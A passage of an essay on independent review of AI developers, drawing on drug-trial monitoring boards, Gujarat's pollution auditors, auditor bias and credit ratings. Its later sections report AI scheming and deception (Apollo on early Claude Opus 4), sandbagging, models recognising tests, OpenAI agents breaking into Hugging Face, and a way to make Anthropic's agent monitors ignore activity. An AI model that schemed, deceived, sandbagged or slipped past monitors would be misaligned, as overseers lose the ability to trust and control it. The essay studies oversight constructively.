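The omission changed the overall result only slightly, but it mattered more for patients with no medical need for aspirin, who made up most of the trial. The article had suggested that only people who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts faced the extra risk, a conclusion the editors called misleading. Even with the three cases added, the data on the lower-risk patients were too limited to rule out chance. The article also presented the overall difference as a reduction in risk with naproxen, which Curfman and colleagues restated as an increase with Vioxx. They found that at least two of the article's authors had known about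 the missing heart attacks four and a half months before publication.

Merck replied that the article "fairly and accurately" represented the study and that the three heart attacks occurred after a predetermined date, according to a press report reposted by the law firm Beasley Allen. Merck set that date before the trial ended but after the board had raised concerns. A Merck employee had also attended all the board's meetings, including its private discussions, and written the minutes. A lawyer for Merck said the employee's presence had not stifled discussion.

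Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair of the monitoring board. Soon after agreeing to the cut-off date, and while some patients were still taking the drugs, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. He told NPR that he had exercised independent medical judgment and that the board had already finished its work when he signed.

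The couple's stock was probably too small a stake to matter much. Merck's shares fell by about 27% the day it withdrew Vioxx, which would have cost them roughly $20,000. A continuing relationship with a company that offers paid work may influence a doctor more, but nothing in NPR's account shows that it changed a vote. The other members also let the trial continue, and NPR reported a tie to Merck for only one of them, who had given paid talks for the company.

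Another Merck trial had no monitoring board. Court documents showed that in April 2001 Merck's own analysis of two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems found 34 deaths on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. That July, Merck gave the FDA figures based on a narrower method, which left out many deaths after patients stopped treatment and showed a smaller difference, 29 deaths to 17.

### APPROVe and the end of Vioxx

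VIGOR ended in March 2000, but the warning on Vioxx's label did not change until April 2002. The Senate Finance Committee examined this delay in its hearing *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). A later analysis of clinical trials, described by Medical Xpress, found a link between Vioxx and cardiovascular risk in data available by December 2000. A board responsible for all the Vioxx trials together could have looked for this link at the time, although such a link is easier to find in hindsight.

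The APPROVe trial tested whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. It assigned 2,600 patients to Vioxx or a placebo for three years and excluded anyone with a history of cardiovascular disease, according to the cardiologists Karha and Topol. BTW Media reports that the initial publication listed 46 patients with confirmed clotting events on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. The cardiologist Steven Nissen writes in *ADAPT* (2006) that the trial's monitoring board recommended ending it, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004.

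The calculation used above for VIGOR shows that chance would produce a split like 46 to 26 about 2% of the time. The APPROVe board therefore acted on weaker statistical evidence than the VIGOR board had seen. But APPROVe compared Vioxx with a placebo, which cannot protect the heart, so the difference could not be attributed to a protective effect, as it had been with naproxen in VIGOR. Merck had also arranged for outside specialists to judge each suspected event without knowing which treatment the patient had received, and after VIGOR everyone knew to look for cardiovascular harm.

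*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026) puts the harm in APPROVe at 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. It multiplies this rate by Vioxx's 80 million users to suggest up to 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. That figure is probably much too high, because most users would have taken the drug for far less time than the patients in the trial.

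In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims against it, without admitting fault. That is about two and a half years of Vioxx sales at their peak rate, and Merck sold the drug for four and a half years after VIGOR. Shareholders lost far more than the settlement amount on the day Merck withdrew the drug, so the delay probably left them worse off too. But in 2000, anyone at Merck who wanted to wait would have been weighing certain sales against a loss that might never happen.

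### A board without a rule, and a rule without independence

A cardiovascular stopping rule would have made it harder for the VIGOR board to let the trial continue. Its members could still have argued that naproxen explained the difference, but they would have had to justify continuing past a limit they had agreed to. Without such a rule, even a board with no ties to Merck could have persuaded itself to wait for clearer data, because the naproxen theory was plausible and the trial was nearly over.

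The cut-off date shows the opposite weakness. Merck followed a fixed rule, but it had chosen the rule late, and the rule happened to favour its drug. xAI's limit on dishonesty had a similar flaw, since xAI announced it alongside a passing score. A rule protects against bias only if it is set before the evidence starts to arrive, or by someone with no interest in the result.

Without a stopping rule, researchers can also halt a trial too readily. ADAPT was testing whether naproxen and another painkiller, celecoxib, could prevent Alzheimer's disease. Its organisers halted treatment in December 2004, amid the alarm over Vioxx and worrying results for celecoxib from another trial. Officials then announced that naproxen, which had supposedly protected patients' hearts in VIGOR, seemed to raise cardiovascular risk. Nissen argues that the early stop left data that nobody could reliably interpret.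 Stopping spared the volunteers a possible risk but left millions of other naproxen users without a clear answer.

### How far the practice carries over to AI models

A monitoring board detects harm by comparing two groups. Heart attacks are common enough that a single case can't be attributed to a drug, so the board has to look for an excess over a control group. An AI developer can compare a new model with its predecessor, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, but the predecessor has faults of its own, which was also the problem with the comparison drug in VIGOR. The closest equivalent to a placebo group would be people doing the same work without the model, but that comparison would be slow and expensive. Comparing users would also miss harm to outsiders, such as the owners of a hacked system.

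Stopping boundaries also need events to accumulate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a harm has doubled from one case in 1,000 to two, a trial needs about 23,500 people in each group. A developer can easily run that many test conversations, but it cannot wait for dozens of real cases in which a model sabotages the training of its successor. Medicine's approach to distinctive drug reactions fits such harms better. The FDA notes that some reactions, such as the severe skin reaction Stevens-Johnson syndrome, are distinctive enough for a single case to show the cause. A record of an agent uploading a malicious package to a public library is the same kind of evidence, so one confirmed case may be the sensible boundary for such behaviour.

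Some of a model's harms will also be new, so nobody will have written a rule for them. Drug trials have this problem too, so the FDA recommends that boards receive summaries of all observed side effects, including those nobody predicted. An AI developer could similarly give reviewers the odd incidents from internal use and testers' vague complaints along with the planned test scores. OpenAI's testers had such a complaint about the flattering version of ChatGPT.

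A model can change between looks, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. A Vioxx pill was the same in the trial's last month as in its first, so the board could add the results together. Retraining a model creates a new product that the old results no longer describe. If the developer also restarts its count of looks, every test is a first look and no correction for repeated testing ever applies. The developer could instead divide one allowance for error among all the versions. If it accepts a 5% chance of passing a flawed model and expects to make five attempts, it would need each test to pass a flawed model no more than 1% of the time.

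The secrecy of interim results is harder to copy in AI development. Merck could keep making pills without seeing VIGOR's interim results, but engineers need to see a model's failures to fix them. Reviewers could keep a separate set of tests secret while engineers saw most of the results. However, a model that recognises tests could still behave differently in them, a problem that doesn't arise when a drug trial counts heart attacks.

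Planned pauses could give an independent board time to review an AI model even when development moves quickly. Drug trials can also be too short for a board to meet in time, and for those the FDA suggests building in pauses so that the board can review the data before the next group of patients enrols. An AI developer could schedule similar pauses before using a model internally, before giving it to a few customers, and before general release. Because the pauses would be in the launch plan from the start, a reviewer would not have to ask for a delay.

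## Pollution auditors paid by the factories they inspect: the Gujarat experiment

Merck chose and paid the doctors who monitored its trial, and nobody can rerun that trial with an independent board. Economists ran a similar test on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. In an experiment described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 industrial plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept hiring and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and checked their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the legal limit.

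### The market for a clean report

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, takes air and water samples, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The High Court, which created the system, had anticipated the conflict of interest. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

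These rules did not work. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time). Plants paid about 24,000 on average, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples. The regulator believed the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them.

### What the economists changed

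The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered the eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers and the regulator changed four things for 233 of the plants.

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
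3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and true pollution under both systems.

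Rechecking one reading in five is a strong deterrent, because an auditor who invents 15 readings has only a 3.5% chance (0.8^15) that none of them will be rechecked. Outsiders could check an AI company's test results in the same way, by rerunning a small random sample that the company could not predict.

### Readings just below the limit

The table compares auditors' readings with the rechecks for particulates (soot and dust) at plants under the old system.

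| Particulate readings | Auditors | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

A clean report gave almost no information about whether a plant complied with the pollution limit. Of every 100 plants, auditors passed 93, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. A plant with a clean report therefore had at least a 56% chance of being over the limit, compared with 59% for a plant picked at random.

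The rechecks found that the true readings did not bunch just below the limit as the reported ones did. They would have if plants had cleaned up only as much as they had to, or if the government had set the limit at a level that plants could narrowly meet, so neither explains the bunching in the reports. xAI reported MASK scores just under its own limit, and without similar rechecks, nobody can tell whether those scores have an innocent explanation.

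The rechecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors had no reason to make a clean client look dirtier, so they probably wrote down plausible numbers because that was cheaper than measuring. Some of the false readings therefore came from skimping rather than favouritism, although the same market rewarded both.

### More truthful reports and less pollution

Across eight air and water pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reforms cut this by 23 percentage points but did not end false reporting. Auditors at the reformed plants still reported 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

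The most persuasive comparison is between reports from the same audit firm. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole experiment, firms that did so were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new terms. Firms that shaded their reports for paying clients reported more truthfully when the client had no say in their pay, so the reform had not simply attracted more honest auditors.

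The plants under the reformed audit system also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

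The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they found it below one and a half times the limit. Truthful reports seem to have changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

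Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, although they call these numbers far from definitive.

### What the package cannot separate

The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. The experiment is very good evidence for the whole package, but it does not prove the claim it is often cited for, that auditors should not take money from the companies they audit. Who pays the auditor may matter less than who chooses the auditor or how likely a recheck is.

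They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. Without random assignment, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. And if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, even an independent auditor would be tempted to invent readings.

The auditors' bonus for accuracy began a year after the other reforms, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, against the trend and with no similar jump at the other plants. The bonus probably caused this, but the researchers had not randomised its timing, so something else could have changed in the same season.

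The trial lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the people doing the rechecks might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. AI evaluation could face the same problem, since the few people able to check a large model tend to know each other and may hope to work for AI companies.

### Bias without lying

An auditor who invents a pollution reading knows it is false. But many alignment findings depend on how someone interprets a transcript, and people can misinterpret one in their own favour without realising it.

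Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the evidence from a real lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Each also privately predicted what a judge would award and earned a bonus if the prediction was close. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the evidence and others afterwards.

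When students knew their roles before reading the facts, the motorcyclists' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle. All the students had the same facts and the same stake in the outcome by the time they made their predictions, so most of the bias must have arisen while they were reading. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this research, concludes that people evaluate information selectively and that the bias can be reduced.

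The result suggests that AI companies could take a simple precaution by having staff grade transcripts before they learn which model produced them or whether a launch depends on the grades. This would not help much if the graders were a safety team that had worked on one model for months, because they would recognise it anyway.

Professionals show the bias too. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five ambiguous accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Half imagined that the company in question had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%, though nobody had a real client or anything to gain. The auditors were also on their guard, because their consent form mentioned "Auditor independence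 and bias" and they had all come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction. However, on a related measure, the auditors' own valuations, the two groups differed by too little to rule out chance.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction" because professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If they are right, even an honest safety researcher's assurance that a bonus or shareholding did not influence their judgment is weak evidence.

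### Why pay for accuracy worked in one place and not the other

The second experiment by Moore and colleagues tested whether money can remove the bias. Participants in groups of four played the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

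Whether the agents had earned a fixed fee, a share of their client's gains or the chance of future business made no significant difference to these private estimates. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, in which every agent earned a fixed fee, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% of agents were that close.

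These findings seem to conflict with Gujarat, where a bonus for accuracy apparently helped. The difference is probably in the task. A pollution auditor who wants to be accurate can take the sample and write down the result, whereas an agent has to undo a bias that he or she can't see. The Gujarati auditors also saw how their first-year readings had scored, while the agents in the laboratory got no such feedback, and $3 is not much money. The researchers also acknowledge that participants in the laboratory studies, unlike real auditors, did not face punishment for fraud.

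Accuracy bonuses at an AI company are therefore more promising for some findings than for others. An outsider can check whether a model left its sandbox in 3% of test runs, so a company could pay its staff according to how accurate their figures are. It is much harder to pay someone for correctly judging that a transcript shows no intention to deceive, because nobody may ever learn the right answer.

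Disclosing the conflict of interest is a more common and cheaper remedy, but it can backfire. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose this incentive. Disclosure may have made them feel entitled to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. The people guessing allowed for the conflict, but not by enough.

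When a company discloses that its evaluators own shares in it, readers have to guess how much to discount the result, unless the company also publishes the transcripts so that they can judge for themselves.

People may also be biased about the rules meant to restrain them. Carnegie Mellon University describes research by Loewenstein and others in which doctors and financial planners showed this bias when assessing conflict-of-interest policies for their own fields. Loewenstein concluded that professionals should help draft such policies, but the medical and financial industries have generally written their own, as AI companies do with their safety frameworks.

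### Credit ratings and one-sided adjustments

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest, with far more money at stake. Banks bundled loans into securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and divided each into slices, some safer than others. Investors wanted slices with the top rating, AAA. The bank paid the agency for the rating and could go to another agency if it didn't like the result.

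*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs rated by one leading agency. The agency's statistical model calculated how much of each CDO deserved a AAA rating, and its analysts could then adjust the result. 84% of the adjustments were upward. On average they added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. These figures come from the study's 2009 draft.

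Analysts made the largest adjustments to the CDOs that had done worst in the model. In the lowest fifth, the model supported a AAA rating for 42.6% of the CDO, and the analysts added another 26.8 percentage points. They added almost nothing in the highest fifth.

Analysts may have good reasons to overrule a model, such as insurance on a CDO that the model leaves out. Griffin and Tang tested several such reasons, including insurance and the manager's experience, and found that they did not explain the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, which should not have happened if the analysts had been adding real information.

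This does not prove that the analysts were dishonest. The head of Standard & Poor's told Congress that there was no evidence of misconduct, and Griffin and Tang thought that was fair, apart from a few embarrassing emails. Each adjustment may have looked reasonable to the people who made it. Researchers could detect the bias only because the agency kept both the model's result and its own, which let them compare the two across hundreds of cases. An AI company could likewise record what its tests alone would imply before managers apply their judgment. If nearly all the managers' changes favoured release, the board would have good reason to worry.

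Adding a second reviewer does little to solve the problem if both reviewers are competing for the same customer. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that credit rating agencies adjusted their ratings further upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA slices rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's also defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them.

Separating roles within a credit rating agency seems to have improved accuracy. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two teams at one agency, in which the team that monitored existing CDOs judged more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. They also cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

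### When reputation keeps a paid reviewer honest

The main argument for letting companies pay their reviewers is that a reviewer caught slanting reports will lose the reputation that makes those reports worth buying. Even Gujarat offers some support for this. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 auditors working under the old system. Fifteen understated pollution on average, seven of them by more than chance would explain, but a few were close to accurate.

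Surprisingly, accurate auditors survived in a market where most clients wanted false reports, and they even seem to have earned more. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged about 12% more than one at the 25th, though with only 17 auditors this could be chance. The more accurate auditor's clients also received about 22% fewer costly penalties from the regulator, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

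The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide. That only works if some plants are clean enough to want an honest report and the regulator can tell good auditors from bad ones, as the head of Gujarat's regulator said it could. It also helped that the regulator inspected about 80% of the plants itself each year and cut off the utilities of about 10%, so plants benefited when it believed their reports. Even under these conditions, honest auditing remained a small part of the market.

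Duflo and colleagues conclude that even very concentrated markets need regulatory oversight. In theory, reputation should work better when there are only a few reviewers, because each has more to lose, but the three agencies that dominated credit ratings still rated CDOs badly. Delay may be part of the reason, since investors discovered how bad the ratings were only when the losses arrived, after the agencies had collected their fees. Gujarat's regulator could compare an audit with its own inspection within a year.

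AI evaluators resemble the rating agencies if the harm they are supposed to foresee is rare or slow to appear. A developer with a sound model would gain by hiring a strict evaluator only if customers or regulators knew which evaluators were strict and rewarded the developer for choosing one. Otherwise the developer has reason to choose a lenient evaluator, which is cheaper, faster and less likely to delay the launch.

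## Outside review of AI developers' safety arguments: the DeepMind case

Unlike the auditors paid by Gujarat's factories, several of the outsiders who have examined AI developers' alignment evidence charged no fee. They still depended entirely on the developer for documents, models and staff to question. In 2026 a team tried to judge one of Google DeepMind's safety arguments with almost none of this access.

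### DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. They claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while evading oversight. The claim was about the model's abilities, whatever its aims. The researchers did not try to prove that those aims were good, which nobody knows how to do.

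The argument has two steps.

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

If both steps are right, the conclusion follows, even if the model lacks only one of the abilities. DeepMind supported the first step with published research and its own analysis of how a model might do harm. For the second, it tested the model on tasks that stood in for real scheming.

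### Who reviewed it, and how

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review on which six people each spent about a day a week for three months. The authors came from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London, and they report no payment from DeepMind. They worked from published documents. A DeepMind researcher clarified the safety case's main claim before they began, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. The paper's main text does not include a reply from the company.

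The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for examining safety arguments that Bloomfield had helped to develop. Each member first read the case alone to avoid being influenced by the others. They then searched every step together for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt it. They made their own list of ways the model could do harm, graded how strongly each kind of evidence supported DeepMind's claims, and wrote three counter-arguments.

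The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This corrects for a developer's bias towards its own product, but it isn't neutral, and the reviewers also wanted to show that outside review is worth having. The number of faults they list is therefore weak evidence, and the individual faults matter more.

### The gaps in the argument

Much of the first step depends on a comparison with human employees. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph supporting this, with no case studies or data. They offered two counterexamples in which serious damage required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost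 the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

These examples weaken the comparison but don't refute it. Both were accidents, and a model that wanted to cause such damage would still have to get a harmful change past the people checking its work. The Knight Capital loss was also below $1 billion, the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. But in the CrowdStrike case, ordinary checks missed a disastrous change, so a scheming model might only need to make a change that looks like an honest mistake.

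DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. The paper also did not specify the model's tools or oversight. Without those details, nobody can check whether it is fair to compare the model to a supervised employee.

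Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's test results moderate evidence that Gemini did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence for the claim DeepMind needed, that Gemini lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, would undermine both halves of the second step.

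Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that DeepMind had a 20% chance of being wrong about stealth and the same chance of being wrong about situational awareness. If the two errors were independent, the chance of being wrong about both would be 4%. If there were also a 10% chance that the model was hiding both abilities, that figure would rise to about 14%.

The case was also likely to go out of date. DeepMind expected it to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. Meanwhile, its engineers would be trying to make the models better at planning and at understanding their circumstances, because customers want both. The reviewers thought DeepMind should have said what behaviour would show that the argument no longer held.

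The reviewers also praised DeepMind's safety case as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model, and described its gaps as typical of the field.

### Whether the review could have affected a release

The review came out on April 27, 2026, about a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it could not have affected that release. An earlier review might not have affected it either, because DeepMind may not have relied on the safety case when it decided to release the model. DeepMind cited the case in its safety report for the model, but its safety framework later described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether the case had contributed to the decision or was only research.

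The reviewers spotted many of the problems on their first reading. They say that if they had been able to exchange questions and answers quickly with the developer, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing, instead of spending weeks reconstructing it. A developer that had to satisfy them before release would then have had a reason to provide the missing material.

Publishing a safety case also exposes a company to criticism that it could avoid by publishing nothing. The reviewers could make this criticism only because DeepMind had explained its reasoning. They worried that their paper might discourage others from publishing, so they tried to keep it constructive.

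### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a better chance of influencing a release because Anthropic gave it an early version of Claude Opus 4 before the launch in May 2025. According to Anthropic's safety report for the model, Apollo advised against releasing this version, even for use inside Anthropic, because of how often Apollo found it scheming and deceiving when deception would help it reach a goal.

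Anthropic did not release that version. It said that its own staff had seen similar problems and that later training had largely removed them, and it released a later version of the model. Its safety report includes Apollo's advice, which suggests that Anthropic was not determined to hide bad news. But the report does not include an Apollo test of the released version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's claim that the later training had worked.

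Early testing gives a developer time to fix a problem, but it also lets the developer dismiss any bad result as out of date. The same outsiders would need to test the final version to show whether the problem was gone. Contact between reviewers was also restricted. When METR began examining Anthropic's evidence on the same model that August, it needed permission to talk to Apollo about what Apollo had seen.

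### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR has reviewed two of the reports in which Anthropic assesses the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic described the first, on models it had already released, as practice for possible future obligations under its safety framework.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft of its internal critique, sample test data and written answers to a checklist of assumptions. In one answer, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

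No one could have found this by reading public documents, and Anthropic might not have found it without the question. METR's other checks were more limited. It tried to compare the company's answers with what employees believed, but could interview only one. During the review, the significant problems on METR's list fell from six to three and the minor ones from 17 to nine, mostly because Anthropic addressed them. METR agreed that the risk was low.

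METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants thought the model could do so within three months, even with better tools. Three had initially said it was likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, though it could not tell how much. If Anthropic questioned only the people who had given the inconvenient answer, it would have missed mistakes in the other direction.

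METR also doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch hidden misalignment, since the model could probably recognise artificial scenarios. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it was more confident because the model had already been on sale for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable evidence to use, but a reviewer asked to approve the model before release would not have had it.

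METR (2026) published two versions of this review because Anthropic improved its report in response to the first. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but instead asked METR, on one minor point, to reveal less about how it had trained the model. METR says it wants to remove the general veto from future agreements.

Outside reviews can also lag behind model development. In the spring, METR (2026), the review more critical of Anthropic, assessed the company's claims about automated research. Those claims covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so the review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had by then.

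### METR's six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates to be investigated, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its planned fixes would work.

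Those questions would have been the most useful for deciding whether to halt a model. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, investigators need to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents to investigate thoroughly. OpenAI did not let the investigators run the main model, which it said it had deactivated and withheld from its own researchers too.

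OpenAI was generous in other ways. It extended the visit from two days to six after the investigators complained of gaps in the data, and gave them a much broader set of transcripts. In total, they received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. The three investigators could not read all of the material in six days, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the attacking agents had been running on the same model. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

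OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the scope and terms of the work. METR says it noted in the report wherever OpenAI removed anything important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits it depends on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

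### How independent the reviewers were

| Evidence reviewed | Who chose the reviewer | Payment | What the reviewer saw | Publication | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case | The reviewers chose the case | None reported from DeepMind | Published documents | Free, after DeepMind could comment | None |
| Early Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Not stated in Anthropic's report | The early model | In Anthropic's own safety report | Advice only |
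| Anthropic's two sabotage reports | Anthropic | METR's policy is to take no fee | Unredacted reports, answers to questions, some internal evidence | After Anthropic's review, with a veto over the second | None, since the models were on sale |
| OpenAI's break-in | OpenAI | No fee, but about $400,000 in model access | Transcripts, messages and staff | Subject to OpenAI's redactions | None |

DeepMind could not veto the review of its safety case, but the reviewers had no internal evidence. METR, which accepted limits on what it could publish, saw far more at Anthropic and OpenAI.

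A veto can distort the public record even if a company seldom uses it. Suppose 30 of every 100 reviews find a serious fault, and developers block half of those 30. Readers would then see 85 reviews, of which 15, or 18% rather than 30%, report a serious fault. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which is a useful protection because people would notice if an announced review never appeared.

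### Two proposals for stronger review

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit of an AI developer deserves. They recommend the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, for all advanced developers, and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. At the second level, auditors would see more internal information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. METR's first review of Anthropic probably belongs near the bottom of this scale, since METR had to accept many of Anthropic's answers without checking them.

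Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit. Companies could apparently still choose their auditors, but standard terms would stop them shopping around for a lenient one. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would see the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

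*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes placing evaluators inside the company, with about the same access as its own risk staff or senior alignment researchers. It cites a trial in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The employee found that changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity so that the monitors ignored it, and that some agents' calls to subordinate agents were unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day. An outsider with only a written safety case would have had little chance of finding either fault.

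Under this proposal, the evaluators would stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would state whether any removal affected their conclusions. Their pay could not depend on what they found. Serious concerns would go to a named senior employee and then, if necessary, to the board. The recommendations include no rule about who selects the evaluators.

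Charnock and colleagues report that Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with continuing access, and that Sam Altman later promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Continuing access would remove one source of bias, because a company that chooses when to invite reviewers can invite them when it expects good news. Anthropic's own safety framework requires much less outside review than continuing access would provide.

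### Would these designs work?

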